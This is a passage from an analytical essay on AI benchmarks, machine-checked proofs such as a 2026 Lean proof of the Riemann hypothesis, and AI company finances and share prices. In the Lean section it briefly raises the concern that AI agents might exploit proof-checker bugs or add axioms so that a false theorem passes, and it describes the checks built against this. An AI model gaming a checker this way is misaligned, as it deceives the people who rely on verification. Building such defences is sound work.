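Akhtar and colleagues' count of 29 depends heavily on how they calculated the error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. For a benchmark with 1,000 questions whose top five systems score between 90% and 92%, that means using about 32, which makes the expected error large and gives a very high index of 0.93. Using the actual 1,000 gives a low index of 0.09. When they checked the effect of switching between these methods, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so a benchmark would count as saturated even if its top five systems were all stuck near 20%.

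Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference between the four benchmarks that kept their test questions private and the 56 public ones, which contradicts the common advice to keep test questions private. Four is too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. But while secrecy stops developers from training on the answers, as DARPA's hidden recordings did in the 1980s, it cannot stop systems from getting better at the task.

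Size seemed to help more, since benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Age had no clear effect. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues also stress that saturation can be good news, because if every leading system passes a sound test, the systems may have mastered the task.

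### ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam

Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests, among the expert-made benchmarks that had lasted unusually well. Later in 2026, AI systems quickly outgrew its newer versions. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out the rule behind a few patterns of coloured squares. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of these environments at launch.

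Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025 because leading models were already doing very well on older exams.

| Test | Earlier best score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% for OpenAI's o3, May 2025 | 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | under 1%, March 2026 | 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra |
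| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted to OpenAI's models | none | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, early 2025 | 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools |

The recent ARC figures come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize for the OpenAI model. Anthropic published the recent exam score when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

The set-up, meaning the software that presents the task to a model and carries out its actions, accounts for almost 30 points of GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. On the standard set-up, Anthropic's model scored higher than Astra. Neither of Astra's scores applies to every customer, because one who uses the model as sold will get something closer to the standard result, while a company with good engineers can build its own set-up. Tools may also explain part of the rise in exam scores from 8% to 74.2%, since exam questions are easier for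 a model that can search the web.

These differences are small compared with the rise in the best score on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, which went from under 1% to 79% in about eight months. An investor who relied on the March results in November would have badly underestimated what the models could do.

### Consistency and paid work

A 50% horizon does not show whether a system fails at random or always on the same tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's tests on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

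AI systems look less dependable on the longest tasks. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only 4 reliably.

Tests of AI on paid work give very different results depending on which jobs they include. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, in which professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on assignments from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. The best model matched or beat the expert a little under half the time. A month later the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, built from 240 real freelance projects such as animations and architectural designs. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

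Both results are more than a year old and do not describe the models of late 2026. The gap between them is still useful because the tests came out within weeks of each other and both measured professional work. GDPval's assignments were mostly self-contained documents, slides and spreadsheets. The freelance projects were longer and often needed several kinds of file and software. An investor who read only one of these reports would have had a very different idea of how soon AI could replace paid workers from an investor who read only the other.

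Companies have since begun to publish data on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data from OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from benchmark scores. Naam puts the best projected 80%-success horizon for 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

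The comparison is rough. Naam calculated the 26.7 hours by converting a combined score from many benchmarks into hours, so it is not a METR measurement. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Employees also hand over jobs that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, while METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite. But even if the ratios of 33 and 41 were ten times too high, real work would still be several times harder for the models than the benchmarks imply. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original, more checkable ones.

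### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning, the source of much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, plausibly explains the gap. It rewards a model for successful attempts, which works well when a computer can mark millions of them by running tests on code or checking a formal proof. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes years to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

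The three researchers call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the models improve. If they are right, profits could arrive later than investors expect even if every benchmark score is accurate.

Models also seem to be improving at open-ended work. METR's researchers judged the models' test designs clearly inadequate at first, but borderline within a year. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew between June and October 2026, although Naam found that it grew much more slowly than the benchmark forecasts had predicted.

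Both sides can be right, since the gap between the two kinds of work can widen while AI improves at both. It is hard to tell whether the gap is widening in general because the two kinds of work have no common unit. A tenfold increase in hours and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" are both large improvements, and nobody can say which is larger. OpenAI's and Google's internal figures come closest to a common scale because they are in hours. They support Kapoor and colleagues' view, but cover only two companies and a few months. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

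This gap supports the most plausible version of the bubble claim for 2026, in which investors see rapid progress on tasks that a computer can mark, assume that the rest of office work will follow at the same speed, and have no good test of that assumption. One important difference from the 1954 case is that the evidence against the assumption is public, and part of it comes from OpenAI and Google, which have strong reasons to want investors to be optimistic.

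### A perfect score sets no upper limit

If a system passes every task in METR's suite, the results rule out a short horizon but set no upper limit. In METR's formula, a longer horizon raises the predicted chance of success on every task, so a horizon of 100 hours fits the results better than one of 50, and 1,000 hours fits better still.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how well OpenAI's model does when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The model had outgrown some of the tests, scoring 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks in the analysis. The central estimate of its time horizon was 7.2 hours, with a 95% interval that ran from 13 minutes to no upper limit.

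A saturated test therefore cannot set an upper limit on estimates of a system's ability, and the lag in evaluation can lead people to underestimate AI systems as well as overestimate them. It led Cotra to forecast too low, even though she knew METR's tests well. In the same year, it led people who extrapolated from benchmarks to expect far longer horizons than employees were getting inside OpenAI and Google.

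The lag alone therefore does not show that AI is overvalued. Even if investors knew a model's time horizon exactly, they would not know how much its maker was worth. A model that could reliably do a month of a programmer's work would earn its maker little if several competitors sold the same ability at close to the cost of running it.

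## Mathematical proofs checked by machine and not yet understood, 2024–2026

A test stops being useful once every leading system passes it, but mathematics has many harder questions that nobody has answered. Its standard of success is also unusually strict, because a proof either establishes its conclusion or doesn't. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies moved from advertising scores on mathematics tests to announcing solutions to famous open problems. Some of the early claims involved problems that someone had already solved. By late 2026, computers could check an enormous new proof in about a day, but nobody could yet explain all of it.

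### FrontierMath and the Erdős problems

Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Mathematicians had written several hundred original problems for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each had a definite answer that a program could check. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, but on 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%.

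The same day, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted the next month that his organisation should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented an earlier announcement. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. It had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on them, and Epoch AI was withholding a separate set from OpenAI.

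When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably let its version compute for longer, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. But outsiders could not separate these explanations, and OpenAI, which gained most from a high score, had held the answers.

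In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Weil deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those solutions.

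Finding forgotten papers is useful work, and nobody needed to dispute the mathematics in them. Weil's error was to claim that the solutions were new, and checking the proofs would not have revealed it. Bloom could correct the claim within days because he knew the catalogue, but most people who read the claim could not have done so.

Seven months later, in May 2026, AI did solve one of these problems by disproving an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*).

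Some disproofs are very easy to check. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* reports that over the summer Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the company's Fable model had found. The conjecture, then 87 years old, says roughly that a set of polynomial formulas can be run backwards whenever their Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the formulas, is a constant other than zero. A sceptic can check the counterexample by confirming that the determinant is such a constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which means the formulas cannot be run backwards. Ordinary algebra software can do both, but a proof that runs to hundreds of pages needs a different kind of check.

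### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. If *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then

a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

A person can accept a short chain of equations at a glance, but the proof checker Lean requires a reason for each equals sign, such as substitution or the distributive law. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each inference against fixed logical rules and a few axioms (starting assumptions), and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

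Anyone writing a formal proof can cite theorems from Mathlib, a shared library, instead of proving them again. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the library's size at nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal version of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents had written in 11 days.

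Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, explains what "checked in Lean" means in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wants answers to four questions before anyone relies on code that an AI system wrote:

1. **Does the formal statement say what the mathematicians mean?** Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is false, yet Lean accepts it as a properly written statement.
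2. **Does the code compile?** Somebody has to run all of it. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** An author could change a definition, or add the desired conclusion as an extra axiom. The kernel would not object, because the conclusion does follow from that axiom. Other programs therefore compare the proved theorem with the original statement and list every axiom it depends on.
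4. **Is the kernel free of bugs that the proof exploits?** Several people have written independent checkers in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others.

Bugs in proof checkers became a more serious worry in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding them. Some people feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. He still built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

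The comparison programs were also ready in advance. In a Lean community (2025) discussion the previous December, a member had wanted one of them, Comparator, thoroughly tested before anyone needed it for a major claim.

No program can check whether a statement matches what a mathematician had in mind, so people have to read the statement and every definition it uses. This can be two lines or several thousand, but it is usually far less than the proof.

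### OpenAI's results of September and October 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that such a breakdown can happen in a fluid pushed by an outside force. The work cost millions of dollars in computing, according to TechSpot, and it set off a dispute over how much credit belonged to human mathematicians.

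OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the two used different arguments. The Lean proof established the theorem, but Lean had not checked the written argument that people were reading.

In early October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. One result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Terence Tao called the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years". Authors soon retracted three of the papers, none of which had come with Lean code, because of a sign error.

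Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 cases (13%) the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, so Lean had not checked it. One paper was about Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In mid-November many of the other files still had not gone through all four of Buzzard's checks, though he had no reason to expect failures.

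A reader who saw a paper beside a Lean file could easily assume that the file proved more than it did. Specialists found the gap within weeks by reading the formal statement. Seven Lean experts were more worried about the rush to formalise everything, and warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

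### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that predicts how many there are below any number *x*. For a trillion it predicts about 37.6 billion. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, limits how wrong the prediction can be. It implies that for *x* above a few thousand

error < √x · ln(x) / 8π

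For a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million and the actual error is about 38,000. Riemann's own statement is about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. It says that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper that a person could read. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the archive, with no comments.

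Alpöge had to prove a statement that someone else had written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. By contrast, the designers of the 1954 translation demonstration chose the sentences to be translated.

Volunteers began compiling the code on the day of release. The table shows what they and the Lean experts checked.

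| What could have been wrong | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | Experts read Mathlib's definitions | It states the classical hypothesis |
| The code | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors |
| A changed definition | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Exact match |
| A hidden assumption | Programs listed the axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones |
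| A bug in the kernel | Several independent checkers examined the proof | All accepted it |

The Riemann hypothesis has been proved. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo also finished that day, and that one independent checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. A few of the slowest runs elsewhere were still going on 22 November, but no check rejected the proof.

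Alpöge had written that he was releasing only the Lean version because an English one, drafted with Claude, ran to more than 250,000 pages of "slop". Nobody could check the figure, but newspapers repeated it, and Bloom said the length surprised him more than the proof. Three days later Alpöge admitted that the number was a joke. *Claude攻克黎曼猜想？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he had thought it too absurd for anyone to believe, and that he apologised. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) put the real length at 60,000 pages but gave no source.

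Some readers took the apology as a confession that the proof was wrong. Alpöge had to explain that he had called the organisation of the code rubbish, not the result. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes how many people passed on a supposed debunking of the proof. The Lean experts had settled the question in a day, but most of the public could not run 17 million lines of Lean, so they had to choose whom to trust.

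The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge denied that the two were connected, and the proof's correctness does not depend on the motive for announcing it.

### Errors in proofs that people understood

Readers often cannot follow every step of a human proof, though people who object to machine proofs sometimes compare them with an ideal human proof in which every reader can. Referees spent years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which relied partly on computer calculations, and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales began the formal version to remove the remaining doubt.

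The classification of finite simple groups is a larger example. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube, and a simple group is one that does not break down into smaller ones. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the "sporadic" groups. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced its completion in the early 1980s, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed more than a thousand pages to fill in 2004.

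In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof in Lean of the whole classification. According to Xena, the file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code.

People still need to check the definitions in Axiom's version. Buzzard found that about 5,600 lines of them determine the meaning of its formal theorem, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. If a faulty definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. This reasoning is less helpful if a definition let in too many groups, because the theorem would then be weaker and easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

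On the same day as the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI and had planned to wait another year. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how some ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the draft did not prove the theorem, although people could read it.

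### Whether a proof needs a reader

De Toffoli and Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, argue that Alpöge's result is not a proof in the sense that matters. Readers can in principle work through a traditional proof themselves, so they do not have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. They can also use its ideas elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede accept that human proofs have gaps and mistakes, and that a formal proof can be checked without understanding, but they want to reserve the word "proof" for something that people can share, understand and learn from.

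Their argument describes well what mathematicians want, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold the word "proof". Nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the result, since anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check with a checker of their choice. Mathematical practice also falls short of the traditional ideal. Hardly anyone could go through all 15,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups alone, and mathematicians who use it have always relied on other people's reading. If mathematicians adopted the stricter definition, they would still need a word for an argument that establishes a theorem beyond reasonable doubt but that nobody understands.

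Buzzard, who has done as much as anyone to promote Lean, accepts what its checks establish but shares part of the complaint. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," he said after the Riemann proof. Hales puts more weight on certainty. He values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science.

A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". Those that depended only on the part now proved became unconditional in November, whether or not anyone could follow Alpöge's argument. But mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for generations, and many therefore hoped less for the answer than for the ideas they expected to find while proving it.

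Tao had argued at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer that, because proofs were becoming abundant, the profession should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and simplifying. He thought the most valuable step was to give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". On 20 November he sorted three new AI-assisted results by how far people had digested them. He ranked a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, as the most digested and the Riemann proof as the least.

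Some number theorists expect the digestion to produce new ideas, and one can already be stated fairly simply. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves, by counting repeated zeros of polynomials. The polynomial (*x* − 3)² has a repeated zero at 3, which counts twice. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. So if it has a zero that counts *M* times at each of *N* points, then

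N ≤ d / M

Making the zeros repeat more often, without raising the degree as fast, gives a tighter limit on the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion to imitate repetition with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Other mathematicians can try that idea on other problems without reading the 17 million lines.

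Within five days, Anthropic staff working with Claude had cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times shorter than the original. Some of the remaining length comes from Lean, because a formal proof spells out steps that people skip. The ratio of formal to human length is called the "de Bruijn factor" (Computational Complexity, 2026). Within ten days, Axiom had extended the method to a wider class of number systems, although its result still depended on three published theorems that Axiom had not formalised.

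Explaining the proof took longer. Rubinstein used three AI systems to produce a 265-page guide in two days, but it reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright. AI did most of the drafting of such guides. Tao has called its record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

Alpöge's timeline for the proof begins on 6 October, when OpenAI published a result that he recognised as a version of Stepanov's method. An idea in an AI-generated proof thus led to a far more important theorem in six weeks, which supports the optimists. But Alpöge could use the idea because he had understood it, which is De Toffoli and Duede's point.

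### What a buyer can learn from a proof

According to the four-link claim, demonstrations support prices while nobody can judge the demonstrations. The Riemann proof was as hard to understand as any demonstration in the history of AI, but experts verified it in about a day. They verified only that output, not the system's reliability.

To judge how often a system succeeds, a customer needs to know how many problems it tried. A company that publishes 700 solutions may have attempted 1,000 problems, for a success rate of 70%, or 70,000 problems, for a success rate of 1%. The list of solutions looks the same in both cases. FrontierMath had its faults, but a reader who sees a score of 25% at least knows that the model failed on the other 75%. Companies sometimes report failures. Anthropic published an account of an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found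 a lesser result.

Failures matter less to a buyer who can easily check the output. If each attempt costs $500 and one in a thousand succeeds, a solution costs $500,000 on average. A laboratory might pay that for a famous theorem, since Lean would show which attempt succeeded.

The cost should also include human labour, because a company that buys Claude does not also get a number theorist to guide it. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, and Alpöge's months of expert guidance. Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, but he had chosen the approach and steered the work towards it.

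It is harder to say whether the ability carries over to other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and points out that people had badly underestimated the technology. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before it appeared they expected it around 2035.

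Yudkowsky's prediction is plausible for software with strict tests and for some kinds of engineering, where a computer can reject bad attempts both in training and in use. We can infer little from it about work without such a test, where AI may be improving more slowly. Models in 2026 that could prove deep theorems were still poor at explaining them, which is some evidence of that difference. Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of success within 40 days at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". That forecast was wrong, but it is only one forecast, and human forecasters were wrong too. Still, an investor who wants to know whether AI can plan a marketing campaign should give more weight to a modest trial on marketing campaigns than to the Riemann hypothesis.

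## AI share prices, revenue and customer evidence, 2023–2026

No program can check whether a share price is justified in the way that Lean can check a proof. But by late 2026, investors had published accounts from a leading AI laboratory with billions of dollars in sales, which backers of earlier AI booms mostly lacked.

### Spending and promises to spend

Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs projection that AI-related capital spending will be about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion a year by 2031. Most of it goes on chips, data centres and power. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter in early 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres. This revenue is spending by Nvidia's customers, so it reflects what they expect to earn from AI, which may differ from what they will earn.

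Technology companies have also made large spending commitments that do not yet appear as debt in their accounts. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve report from November that puts these commitments at more than $3 trillion. About $1 trillion is for leases that have not started. The rest consists of "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a company pays for capacity even if it does not use it, and of guarantees to cover a landlord's loss if a data centre turns out to be worth less than agreed.

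Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, adds the commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI and arrives at a little over $4.6 trillion. That sum probably counts some capacity twice, because Anthropic promises to pay Google for computing, and Google promises to pay the owner of the building that houses the computers. Google can use Anthropic's payments to cover the rent, but it still owes the rent if Anthropic cannot pay, so one company's failure could spread to others.

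### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter figures on 2 November. The table draws on reports of both filings. The adjusted margin leaves out charitable donations and staff pay in shares.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
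| April–June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Anthropic's net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. If a lender puts in $100 and the shares it can claim rise in value to $300, the company owes something worth $300 and records a $200 loss, although it has paid out no money. Most of Anthropic's net loss therefore arose because investors had raised their valuation of the company. Its operating loss was about $1.3 billion, or roughly 1% of the net loss.

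Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called Anthropic profitable, citing the $3.9 billion in cash it had generated in the first half of the year. Days later, new figures showed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and recorded $2 billion for matching its employees' donations. Without the donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

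Anthropic's commitments are a bigger risk than its operating loss. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and Zitron notes that more than $435 billion of this cannot be cancelled. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit. It can therefore pay for a while without new investors, but it needs far higher sales to meet all its commitments.

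OpenAI seems to have lost more than Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion that quarter and an operating margin of around −122%, which implies a loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic's margin was about −35%. OpenAI's figures are unaudited, and the two companies may define their costs differently.

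### The share sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Anthropic (2026) reported that 1.127 billion shares were sold for about $93.5 billion, including an extra allotment for the banks that ran the sale. Trading began on 19 November, a day before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, so the offering price does not show how investors responded to the proof.

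At $1.5 trillion, the company was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. On its first day of trading in 1999, eToys was worth about 260 times its total sales to date.

Anthropic's share price still requires a lot of growth. For a buyer at $83 to earn 10% a year for five years, the company must be worth about $2.4 trillion by the end. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, it will need a yearly profit of $97 billion. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it will need yearly revenue of about $390 billion, nearly six times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's revenue grew by a larger multiple in the year to September 2026, but rapid growth becomes harder as a company gets larger.

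### Do showings move prices?

Economists test whether news affects prices with event studies, which compare a share's change in price with what one would have expected from the market that day:

abnormal return = share's return − (usual sensitivity × market's return)

If a share usually moves twice as much as the market, it would be expected to fall 3% when the market falls 1.5%. If it falls 17% instead, the abnormal return is −14%.

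*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) examined how share prices responded to the release of ChatGPT. It sorted American companies by how much of their employees' work such systems could do. In the period after the release, shares in the most exposed companies returned 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed. Investors evidently expected the most exposed companies to save money.

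In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at bonds instead. If people expect much faster economic growth soon after seeing a new model, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so long-term interest rates should rise. After major releases in 2023 and 2024, long-term rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, so the releases do not seem to have made bond investors overly optimistic about growth.

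Both studies show that AI news moves prices, but neither isolates demonstrations that nobody could judge. Anyone could try ChatGPT, and later models came with test scores. The four-link claim also requires that prices move because people cannot check the news.

### The DeepSeek fall of January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download, and reported scores close to those of OpenAI's best public model. In December 2024 it had said that the final training run for the model underneath R1 used about $5.6 million of chip time. Many people repeated this figure as the full cost, but it excluded earlier research and experiments.

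Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. Investors feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips.

Programmers had been able to test R1 for a week by then, so its reliability was easier to check than that of most American models. Outsiders could not verify the cost. They also could not know whether cheaper models would reduce demand for chips or increase it by making AI affordable to more people. Demand rose, and Nvidia's shares reached a new record that June.

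The week's delay is hard to explain if investors were only responding to new information about DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart the weekend before the fall, which brought the story to people who don't read technical papers. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a public event like this can lead investors who already had doubts to sell. But Nvidia recovered, so the fall is poor evidence that its earlier price had been a bubble.

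### The software falls of February 2026

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released plug-ins for Cowork, its agent for office work, including one for legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell about 16%, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell almost 20%. Later that month IBM's shares fell 13% in a day after Anthropic wrote that its coding agent could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use on IBM machines.

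Investors knew very little about reliability on either day. The legal plug-in was mostly written instructions that anyone could read, but nobody had published a test of how often it misread a contract, and Anthropic advised users to have lawyers review the results. This is the clearest recent case of share prices moving in response to an unmeasured ability.

The prices fell, however, so ignorance about the plug-in may have led investors to undervalue Thomson Reuters. Investors also had other reasons to sell. Software shares had already been falling for weeks, and on the day IBM's shares fell, investors were passing around an essay that imagined AI causing an economic crisis. Some may also have cared less about the quality of the first plug-in than about learning that Anthropic meant to compete with its customers.

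### Anthropic's shares after the Riemann proof

Anthropic's own shares offered a more direct test in November. The table gives their price at several points.

| Date | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 | Offering price |
| 19 November | opened at $111.50, closed just over $97 | First day of trading |
| 20–22 November | about $89 | Release of the Riemann proof; experts confirm it |
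| 24 November | fell to $75.61, closed at $81.91 | First close below the offering price |
| 30 November | closed at $106.45 | Up about 16% in a day |
| 3 December | reached $123.18 | Record high during trading |

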